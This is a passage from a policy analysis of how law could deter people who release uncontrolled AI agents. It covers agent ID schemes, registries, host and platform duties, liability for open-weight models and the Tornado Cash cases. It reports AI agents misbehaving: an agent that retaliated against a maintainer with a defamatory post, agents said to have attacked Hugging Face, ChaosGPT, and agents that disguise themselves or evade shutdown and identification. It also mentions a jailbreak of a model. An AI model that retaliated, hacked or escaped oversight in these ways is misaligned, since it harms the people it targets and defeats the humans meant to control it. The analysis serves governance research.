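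The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how businesses can apply existing identity standards to their agents. It would produce a voluntary practice guide. The project would focus on agents inside organisations and would not, at first, address "external agents from untrusted sources", such as the man's. According to the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 responses and was still planning the demonstration in November.

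### Senator Warner's registry

The AI AGENT Act is the most developed American proposal for a registry, though the bill is mainly about shopping. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would require large online platforms to let people use agents of their choice, and Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as consumer protection for e-commerce.

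The June text of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in return for access to platforms. Providers could register by self-certifying, and the FTC or an approved private body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Agents would have to record their actions and act in their users' interests. The FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

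The draft bill counts a person who runs an agent for himself as a provider, so the man would have to register before his agent could use one of these special entrances. But the bill applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and his agent could break into 400 small businesses without using any such platform. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not deal with agents that operate a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. Such an agent would not need the special entrance, so it might never need to register.

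The draft would exclude uncontrolled agents almost by accident, because it defines the agents it covers as ones whose authority the user can revoke. The man could not honestly register an agent that he had made impossible to stop. If he lied on the form, prosecutors could charge him with making a false statement to a federal agency, which might be easier to prove than an intention to hack. They could not bring that charge if he never filled in the form.

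The bill does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill was before the Senate commerce committee when the firm wrote its analysis. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Rules in the EU, China and Singapore

Existing duties to disclose or register AI were mostly written with companies in mind. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that somebody who knows this may still not know which system it is. The act also requires providers to register high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in a database. An agent told only to earn money would not obviously belong in any of the high-risk categories.

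China requires companies to file details of certain algorithms with its internet regulator, including those behind public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These filings identify the company offering a service, but not each person who runs an agent on a downloaded model. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary.

### What an ID would do to the releaser's calculation

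Suppose a man believes that launching an uncontrolled agent carries a 2% chance of punishment, and that the punishment would be as bad for him as losing $500,000. His expected penalty is $10,000. He expects to gain $20,000, so he launches the agent. If agent IDs raised the chance of punishment to 6%, his expected penalty would be $30,000, which is more than he expects to gain.

That only works if he uses an ID, and someone who expects trouble will not. He can run an open-weight model on his own machine or a rented server without getting a token from an identity provider, so his chance of punishment stays at 2%. The 400 businesses would not see an ID during the attack either, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw never reaches the page where they would check for one. They would have to trace the server instead, with whatever help its host could give.

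IDs are more promising for people who are not trying to hide. South and colleagues suggest that a company could register each agent automatically when a customer creates it. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. A careless experimenter's agent would then have an ID unless he deliberately removed it. Registration would also be a good moment to warn him, as Britain's adverts warned people who searched for booters.

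Congress could go further and make it a crime to knowingly run an unregistered agent that nobody can stop. As with a crime of launching such an agent without insurance, prosecutors would not have to prove the intent that hacking law requires. The law would not help police find the person running the agent, but it would make a conviction more likely once they had.

A registry that took operators at their word might even attract fraudsters, who could register under false names to look respectable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite research from 2009 which found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a badge.

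### Refusing service to unidentified agents

Supporters of IDs argue that a releaser who does not register can still be deterred if websites, marketplaces and payment services refuse to deal with unidentified agents. An agent without an ID could then do less, which would lower the releaser's expected gain even if his risk of punishment stayed the same. At a 2% chance of punishment, he stops releasing agents once his expected gain falls below $10,000. If refusals cut the gain only to $12,000, a chance of punishment above 2.4% would be enough to deter him.

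How much refusals of service would reduce an agent's income depends on how it makes money. Like a demand for bonds, refusals would hurt agents that need customers but not agents that steal, so they could stop the fairly harmless agents while leaving the most harmful ones with their income. They might even push an agent towards crime if it has been told to earn money and every honest customer turns it away.

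Websites would also have to recognise unidentified agents before they could refuse them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that only seven publish stable details that websites can use to verify them. Six, though made by known developers, present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that agents can also solve many of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. The paper is part of a body of research on recognising agents from traces in their browsing. This approach might help, but a strict filter would sometimes turn away real people.

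Websites also cannot refuse everything that has no signature. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots made up more than half of web traffic, over a year earlier than Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted. Much of this bot traffic comes from ordinary programs, such as those that check prices or index pages for search engines. These programs have no agent ID, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend an ID system to all of them. They suggest giving agents a separate channel with fewer restrictions, so that operators have a reason to identify themselves. A service could then close that channel during an attack without shutting out its human users.

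Remote ID for drones is the legal scheme that most resembles agent IDs. American rules require most registered drones to broadcast an identifier and their operator's position, and the authorities can match the identifier to an owner. A hobbyist who buys a drone with a built-in transmitter complies automatically, but a smuggler can build one without a transmitter. The police can at least see and sometimes seize a drone that isn't broadcasting, whereas an unidentified agent may look like any other visitor to a website.

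Figures from the web give some idea of how well companies follow a rule that nobody enforces. Many publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to avoid. Digiday reports that, according to TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, 30% of visits by AI bots collecting content in the last quarter of 2025 ignored explicit instructions in that file. For one of OpenAI's bots, the figure was 42%.

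TollBit has an interest in making the problem look serious, but its count probably misses bots that successfully disguise themselves. The comparison is also imperfect because robots.txt is only a request, whereas a website that demands an ID can refuse entry. Still, the figures suggest that voluntary identification would leave large gaps even among companies with reputations to protect. People who knowingly release uncontrolled agents would presumably comply less.

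Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper advises caution about refusing agents that lack IDs. It recommends limited experiments in which services let these agents in but restrict how quickly they can act. It proposes strict requirements only for services where an agent can have a large effect on the world, such as those that move large sums of money or contact people. Those services seem the right place to start. A bank, for example, already has to check who its customers are, and few of them need to stay anonymous.

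### Stolen and borrowed IDs

Requiring IDs would create a market for them. If the man could buy a stolen ID for $1,000, he would keep $19,000 of his gain, and his chance of punishment would stay at 2% or fall because the trail would lead to somebody else. He might also pay a friend to register the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent. They expect some people to hesitate to lend their IDs, because the borrower's behaviour could permanently damage the lender's reputation. Making lenders liable for what the agent did would give them a stronger reason to refuse.

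Some of the 400 businesses would have their own agents, and an agent that broke into their computers could copy the private keys and act in their names without buying anything. A stolen key works until its owner notices the theft and cancels the key. Even without the key, an eavesdropper who captured a request signed under Web Bot Auth could in some cases reuse it on the same website until the signature expired. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

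If investigators trust IDs too much, an innocent person whose key was stolen may have to show that the system failed, without the money or expertise to do so. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. That is fair to the innocent, but it also lets any guilty operator plausibly claim that someone stole his key.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

An identity provider that handles every login can see which websites each agent visits. If people use agents to shop, read the news and contact their doctors, the provider's records will reveal a great deal about them. South and colleagues call this a potential single point of surveillance. One remedy is to give an agent a different pseudonym at each website, so that websites cannot match their records of it. Another is a credential that proves one fact, such as that the agent acts for a real person, without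 revealing the person's name.

Both remedies make it harder to collect information on innocent people, but they can also make it harder to trace guilty ones. If nobody can connect a pseudonym to the person behind it, the credential does not raise that person's chance of punishment. One compromise is to let an intermediary connect them under a court order, but the intermediary would then hold a list that hackers would like to steal and that a repressive government could demand.

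Anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing it could discourage whistleblowers, expose people to harassment and make them less willing to express new ideas. An employee might reasonably want to use an agent to send documents to journalists anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a law that made every agent publish its operator's name would be open to challenge. A law that required IDs only for payments would be much easier to defend.

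### The power of gatekeepers

Whoever decides which IDs to accept also controls which agents can do business. A platform that sells its own shopping agent could reject a competitor's and call it a security measure. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents might be locked out or forced to rely on a large AI company unless those agents have an easy way to get IDs.

Senator Mark Warner's draft is meant to limit this power. Platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. A platform that refused one on security grounds would have to explain why, give the provider time to fix the problem and report the refusal to the FTC, which could overrule it. No single platform or agent company could own the bodies that certify agents.

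These protections cause delays, which matter when an agent is doing damage. The draft would let a platform keep an agent out while the agent's provider fixed a security problem, so the platform would not have to wait for the FTC. But only large platforms would have these duties. A hosting company or a small payment service could refuse anyone, and a person refused by several of them would have nowhere to appeal.

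## Anonymous operators and open-weight models

Someone who wants to stay hidden will not give his agent an ID, so investigators have to identify him from records that companies keep for other reasons. The developer of a commercial AI model has some of the best records. Each time an agent decides what to do next, it sends a request to the developer's computers under a customer's account. The developer can see who pays for the account and what instructions the agent received. It can also close the account, which stops the agent unless the agent can switch to another model.

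When an agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer has no record of the agent's requests and cannot cut off its access. The person releasing the agent downloads the model's parameters once, then runs the model on a machine they own or rent. The developer may have a log of downloads, but it cannot tell which one ended up in the agent, and people also pass copies to each other. It cannot withdraw or repair a copy that has been downloaded.

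Companies other than the model's developer may still be involved. The largest open-weight models need several specialised processors, which few hobbyists own, so most would have to rent them. Some people pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. That company has much the same records as a commercial developer and can cut the agent off in the same way.

### Where a releaser may leave a trace

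Somebody has to pay for the first server, and the host normally has billing details and connection logs. The agent may also need email or social media accounts, which a person often has to help open. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, setting up the agents' email accounts "required significant human assistance".

Courts can order companies to hand over such records. The Desk's *GitHub ordered to identify Twitter source code leaker* (2023) reports that Twitter obtained an order against GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after an anonymous user posted some of Twitter's code there. According to the text quoted in AskWoody's *Court ordered GitHub to disclose users leaking Twitter code*, GitHub had to disclose the user's names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses and billing information.

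Twitter used a shortcut in copyright law that lets a court clerk issue the demand for records. The 400 businesses in the running example could not use it, because their complaint is about break-ins rather than copyright infringement. They would have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge for permission to demand the host's records.

Payments can identify someone years later. Roman Sterlingov was arrested ten years after the 2011 opening of Bitcoin Fog, a service he ran that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges considered the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Boasting can also identify people, as it did with some worm authors.

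Records may lead investigators to an agent but not to a person. IST's workshop report *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* notes that current logging assumes an identifiable human is behind each action. If an agent rents a server with its own earnings, the agent is in effect the hosting company's customer. Investigators also have to establish which agent did the damage, a problem that *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats as unavoidable for any system of accountability.

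Suppose investigators must trace the man through a host, a payment company and an internet provider, and each has a 60% chance of holding a useful record. They would reach him about 22% of the time (0.6³), above the 4% chance of punishment that would deter him. But if the police pursued only one such case in ten, his chance of punishment would fall to about 2%, even if every suspect they found went to prison.

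### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, free charting software that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

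Nobody knew who was running the agent. The Shamblog reported in a follow-up that the agent's activity log showed it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. He asked its operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

The operator did so anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to a further post on The Shamblog, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything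 the agent did. The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Nobody could check this story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

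No legal action seems to have followed. In Weiss's March 2026 interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he did not consider the post libellous. He said finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub, another to Google for the email account, and perhaps more. He had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

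The operator could still send the agent messages and apparently switched it off, so they had not released it in the strict sense. But Shambaugh could not have known that while the agent was attacking him. He called it "untraceable" at the time, but his later account of the subpoenas does not quite support that. GitHub and the AI companies probably had useful records, though nobody with the legal power to demand them is known to have tried.

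Victims with small losses will often make the same choice. If identifying the man in the running example cost $20,000 in legal fees, none of the 400 businesses would spend that alone to pursue a $5,000 loss. Together they would pay only $50 each, but they would first have to discover that the same agent had attacked them all.

### Agents whose makers hold no keys

Identifying the maker does not stop an agent that runs inside a sealed processor and generated its own keys there. Hu and Fangting point out that such an agent only freezes when its money runs out, and anyone can restart it, even decades later, by adding money to its wallet.

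Software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain, can be similarly hard to stop. When an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain could reverse the theft only by changing the rules of the whole network. Some users refused and kept using the old version.

Agents are not yet fully independent, according to Qu and colleagues. Most existing attempts depend on a single source of income, usually selling novelty cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's policy could ruin them.

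Some people think it is worth making agents independent. Xu argues that an agent can't do business efficiently if a human has to open its bank account and approve each payment, especially if it makes millions of payments, each worth a fraction of a cent. Xu would have software hold a customer's money and release it once the agent proved it had done the work, which would replace the courts in payment disputes. This would not help anyone outside the transaction, such as the 400 businesses.

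According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability. She finds that all of them fail when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer, because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help, because corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always had human officeholders whom a court could question or replace.

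Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, financial backing, records of their history and a means of suspension. Suspension could work even against someone who released an agent without registering, if another party, such as the agent's host, could suspend it.

### What a court could order

A judge could order the man to stop his agent, but he couldn't obey. Courts jail people for civil contempt to make them comply, so being unable to comply is normally a defence, although judges have less sympathy for someone who caused the problem himself. The judge could more usefully order him to hand over the agent's code, its wallet addresses and a list of its servers. He might refuse on the grounds that doing so would incriminate him.

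The court could also order a host to disconnect the agent, since even a host that cannot look inside a sealed processor can turn the machine off. An agent is therefore unstoppable only if it has copies on machines that the authorities cannot find or reach.

American courts have already authorised something similar against malicious software. In 2011 a judge let the government replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop. That worked because Coreflood was built to run commands from its servers. An agent that accepts no outside commands could not be stopped this way, so the police would have to remove its copies one machine at a time.

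Qu and colleagues suggest targeting an agent's money. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, but companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the coins it holds. The GENIUS Act, a US law from 2025, requires these issuers to be technically able to obey orders to freeze coins. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to depend on such companies, and compare it to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. Freezing an agent's coins would leave it unable to pay for computing, but would not stop an agent that runs on computers it has broken into.

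Their comparison with animals also suggests acting earlier, since the law punishes people for abandoning animals. They imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They then look for ways around it, ending with an agent that hires people to pass identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist. A law against abandoning agents would avoid this weakness if it punished the person who launched the agent, but the police would still have to find that person.

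### Tornado Cash

Courts have already dealt with software that its developers could not alter. Tornado Cash, launched on Ethereum in 2019, pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the core programs, known as smart contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

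Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers property, and the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

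By the same reasoning, the Treasury might be unable to sanction an agent's code if nobody controlled it. But the ruling interpreted one sanctions law, and it does not prevent a court from seizing the proceeds of a crime, ordering a host to disconnect a server or punishing whoever launched the software.

The government continued to prosecute Roman Storm, one of the founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. His conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports his defence.

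Storm asked the judge to acquit him, saying the evidence was legally insufficient. The judge heard arguments but signalled that she might not rule soon, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. In August 2026, with that motion still pending, she moved his retrial on the other two charges to April 26, 2027, as reported in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

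The Tornado Cash prosecution concerned more than publishing code. The founders had also run the website through which many people used Tornado Cash, and prosecutors argued that they had profited from it. The DeFi Education Fund therefore exaggerated when it told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of Congress from both parties nevertheless proposed a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from such prosecutions.

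A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Pertsev argued that he could not have prevented criminals from using the software. The judges replied that he and his colleagues had designed it that way. He appealed. The court's reasoning would damage the defense of anyone who releases an uncontrolled agent and then pleads that he cannot stop it. But the Tornado Cash developers had known for years that criminals were using their software, whereas the man in the running example had no such warning about his agent.

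### Publishers of open-weight models

If nobody can find the releaser, victims may try to sue the company that published the model. They could argue that publishing it was negligent because misuse was foreseeable. The publisher would reply that the releaser's decision to launch an uncontrolled agent was the real cause of the damage. That reply is weaker if such misuse was the risk that made publication negligent. The publisher might also claim a constitutional right to free speech. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, but it is unclear whether a model's parameters qualify.

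California's SB 1047 would have given publishers a more specific duty. Developers of the most expensive models, including open-weight ones, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters, such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The argument for liability is that publishers cannot recall a model once they release its weights. The publisher is the last party able to test the model and withhold it, and often the only one able to pay for serious harm. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. People can manipulate commercial models too, but a commercial developer can fix the problem for all its customers at once. Users of an open-weight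 model can also remove its safety restrictions altogether.

There is also a serious case for open weights. Security researchers can examine a model's parameters, and a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms can build products without permission from a larger competitor, and no foreign government or supplier can suddenly cut off their access. Open weights also help research on unsafe agents, since four of the six agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues ran on an open-weight model.

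According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they said strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought open models were more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells processors used to run open ones.

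Heavy liability could prevent useful releases because a company that gives a model away earns little from it. If a free model would bring its users $100 million in benefits and lead to $10 million in damage, releasing it would gain society $90 million. But a publisher who had to pay for all the damage would keep the model private to avoid losing $10 million. If the expected damage were $200 million, the same rule would rightly stop the release.

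A duty to test models and withhold unusually dangerous ones would be easier to justify than liability for everything users do. But it would not affect models people have already downloaded, and American courts would struggle to enforce it against a publisher in China. The EU exempts many non-commercial publishers from its product liability rules.

### Cloud hosts

Unlike a publisher, a cloud host can check who its customer is and switch off the customer's machine. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, under a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers. For an American like the man in the example, a host would only need to establish that he was not foreign. Congress could extend the identity checks to all customers, as it has done for banks.

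Identity checks would raise the man's chance of punishment and might deter careless experimenters, but they would not stop someone who used his own computer, a stolen identity or a host in a country with no such rule. Innocent customers would bear most of the cost. If each check cost $2, checking a million customers would cost $2 million, as much as the damage from one release like the man's. The checks would have to prevent at least one such release per million customers to pay for themselves. They would also give hosts another collection of identity documents to protect and exclude some people who have no such documents.

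A duty to shut down agents on notice would not require the host to identify their operators. EU law comes closest to such a duty, because under the Digital Services Act a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal activity and does not act quickly.

American law gives hosts less reason to act. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims that treat them as the publisher of a customer's content, though it is less clear that it covers an agent's break-ins. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to remove the group's accounts. A host that ignored a specific warning about an agent's ongoing attack would be easier to hold liable, but a new law would make its duty clearer.

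The benefit of a notice depends on how quickly it leads the host to stop the agent. Suppose the man's agent broke into 20 computers a day, doing $100,000 of damage each day. If a victim complained after three days and the host acted a day later, the damage would stop at $400,000 instead of $2 million. If the agent attacked all 400 computers in one night, a notice would come too late. If it had copied itself to other hosts, each of them would need a notice too.

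A host that is liable for ignoring notices, but not for obeying false ones, will tend to shut down any customer who attracts a complaint. A business could then take a competitor offline by filing a false notice. Legislators could reduce this risk by penalising false notices and giving customers a quick way to appeal.

### Platforms

Platforms can remove what an agent posts and close its accounts. Their terms of service usually allow this, and Section 230 protects them from most lawsuits whether they remove a post or leave it up. A law could instead require them to act when notified or to label agents' accounts. Shambaugh has called for platforms to enforce rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners.

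Such duties would be most useful against scams, harassment and false accusations. The MJ Rathbun agent's account and blog were both on GitHub, so one company could have removed the attack within minutes. But Shambaugh wanted GitHub to keep the account as a public record of what had happened. A good rule would therefore require platforms to suspend an agent's account and preserve its records.

The main drawback is the harm to lawful speech. Shambaugh himself did not think the post was libellous, and platforms required to remove every angry post about a named person would suppress much fair criticism.

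### Releasers abroad

Identifying a releaser achieves less if his country won't extradite him. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a member country that refuses extradition only because the suspect is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors if asked, but Russia and China have not joined. A newer United Nations convention, opened for signature in October 2025, contains a similar duty but needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

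Neither treaty would close the gap in American hacking law. The United States could not request the extradition of someone abroad who released an agent and was reckless about a break-in if such recklessness is not a crime under American law.

A suspect who is safe from arrest at home may still be arrested abroad. American agents arrested Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card data, in the Maldives in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. For someone who expects to stay at home, the penalty is mainly the loss of foreign travel. If the man in the running example lived in Russia, valued that loss at $100,000 and saw a 10% chance that American prosecutors would charge him, his expected penalty would be $10,000, half of what he expects to gain.

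The Treasury can also freeze a foreign releaser's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with him. The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not prevent this, because it concerned software that nobody owned, not the people who wrote it. Sanctions would matter to someone who keeps money in dollars but hardly at all to a hobbyist with a local bank account.

Whether authorities can shut down an agent depends on where its servers are, not where the releaser lives. If someone in Russia rented servers in Virginia, an American judge could have them disconnected the same day. If the servers were in Russia, American authorities would need Russia's help to disconnect them. Without it, they could only block the agent's traffic and freeze money that passed through companies under US jurisdiction.

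## Provocateurs and ideologues who welcome the harm

So far the man in the running example has wanted only to make $20,000. Suppose he also wants his agent to do damage, or wants people to talk about it, and that this is worth $600,000 to him. His gain is then $620,000, and he still regards prison as a loss of $500,000. The chance of punishment would have to exceed 124% (620,000 / 500,000) to deter him, so no amount of policing would be enough, even if it made prison certain.

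At a 4% chance of punishment, a longer sentence would deter him only if he regarded it as a loss of more than $15.5 million ($620,000 / 0.04).

It also matters when he gets what he wants. If he wants the damage, he enjoys it whether or not the police catch him. If he wants a trial, perhaps as a platform for his views, he gets it only if they do. Writing T for the value he places on the trial, he releases the agent when

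G > p × (S − T).

Suppose he doesn't care about the damage but values a trial at $600,000. Being arrested and imprisoned is then worth a net $100,000 to him. Better tracing would make the release more attractive to him, because his expected gain rises from $24,000 at a 4% chance of punishment to $70,000 at a 50% chance.

### What the calculation leaves out

Few people are so single-minded. Many provocateurs want attention but would hate prison, and they can often get attention legally. Deterring a provocateur who values notoriety at $100,000 takes a 20% chance of prison if he has no other way to get it. If he could get attention worth $90,000 by livestreaming an agent in a sealed test environment, breaking the law would gain him only $10,000 more, and a 2% chance of prison would deter him.

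Anyone who releases an agent for fame has to claim credit, which makes them easier to find. A pseudonym still gives investigators something to trace, and it brings less fame.

Supporters usually have weaker motives than leaders. Suppose a friend who half shares the man's views would get $5,000 worth of satisfaction from lending him a server, and would regard prosecution as a loss of $250,000. A chance of prosecution just above 2% would deter the friend, even though the man would go ahead however likely prosecution was.

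Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* argues against the view, common among writers on terrorism, that threats are unlikely to work on committed people. A threat that doesn't deter a person willing to die may still deter the people who give him money or shelter. As examples of the opposing view, the article quotes a RAND study that called deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism and a similar statement from George W. Bush's National Security Strategy.

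### Agents released to make a point

In April 2023, someone used the free software Auto-GPT to set up ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* also lists establishing global dominance and attaining immortality among the agent's goals. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the user switched on a "continuous mode" and typed "y" after a warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

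The agent planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons and write an article about them. Futurism reported that it also tried to recruit a second agent, which replied that it stood for peace. When Vice wrote about the project, its only effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* cited ChaosGPT as a sign that "Individual bad actors pose serious risks". The episode is good evidence that some people will give an agent a terrible goal, though this user may not have wanted the goal achieved, since making a video of a clumsy agent looks more like entertainment. The user could also have closed the program, so ChaosGPT was not uncontrolled in the strict sense. Giving the same goal to agents as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would be far more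 dangerous, even as a joke.

The Shamblog published the file that set the personality of MJ Rathbun, the "social experiment" agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, not to be obnoxious and not to leak private information. It also included the line "Everything else is fair game", but no instruction to attack anyone. When the agent reported complaints about its post, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

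Shambaugh considered attention, ideology and trolling as possible motives, but noted that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit trolling well. He thought the operator had probably become too interested in the experiment to stop it. That would be evidence of indifference rather than a wish to make Shambaugh suffer.

Ideology is most obvious among people who build agents that pay for themselves. According to a paper quoted in the forum post *ode to tunnel vision*, the credo of the Spore.fun platform is that "AI must be created only by AI" and that unsuccessful agents must destroy themselves. CryptoRank reports that Sigil Wen announced Automaton on February 17, 2026. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Wen presented it as the birth of superintelligent life. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied,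 "Bro, this is wrong."

Yet the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* forbids agents to do harm, deceive people, steal or enter other systems without authorization, and tells them to accept death before breaking the rule against harm. The rules may not work, and anyone who downloads the code can delete them. But a court could not infer from Wen's enthusiasm for independent agents that he, or someone who runs his software, wants damage. Neither project appears to have led to a prosecution.

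None of these people clearly wanted serious harm. Evidence about people who do has to come from other crimes.

### Hijackers with and without a cause

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, compared hijackers who had political aims with those who did not. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with especially complete information on 828 of them, all before 1986. They classed an attempt as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands, and estimated how the rate of new attempts changed after each security policy.

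In early 1973, American airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. The study's estimates imply that non-terrorist hijacking attempts then fell by about 63% and terrorist attempts by about 47%. The analysis included only 123 terrorist attempts, and their decline was not statistically significant.

Dugan and her colleagues conclude that the policies had no impact on terrorist attempts, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the support for a difference weak.

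Metal detectors can deter hijackers, but they also keep a gun off the plane even if its owner would be glad to go to prison. The study could not separate these two effects. Cuba's decision to make hijacking a crime is a better test of punishment. Attempts to divert planes to Cuba fell by about 34% afterwards. But most of those hijackers wanted to live in Cuba, so being arrested on arrival would defeat their purpose in a way that it would not for someone who wanted a trial.

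Successful hijackings encouraged imitators. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after several successful hijackings close together, but not after several attempts close together when successes and failures were counted alike. They also describe a 1986 study of hijackings in the United States, in which Robert Holden found that each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts, half of them within 44 days, while failed hijackings led to none.

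If agent releases spread as hijackings did, shutting an agent down quickly might discourage imitators more than jailing its releaser a year later. But it is hard to know what a provocateur would count as failure. In the hijacking data, an attempt is unsuccessful if the police arrest or kill the hijackers on landing, and by that definition the attacks of September 11, 2001 failed. A provocateur might likewise consider his release a success even if the agent did nothing, as long as his arrest made the news.

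### Backlash in Northern Ireland

Punishment can also provoke more of what it is meant to stop. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimated how six British measures between 1969 and 1992 changed the risk of new attacks by Irish republicans. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three measures preceded an increase, one preceded a decrease, and two seemed to have no effect.

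| Measure | What the British authorities did | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
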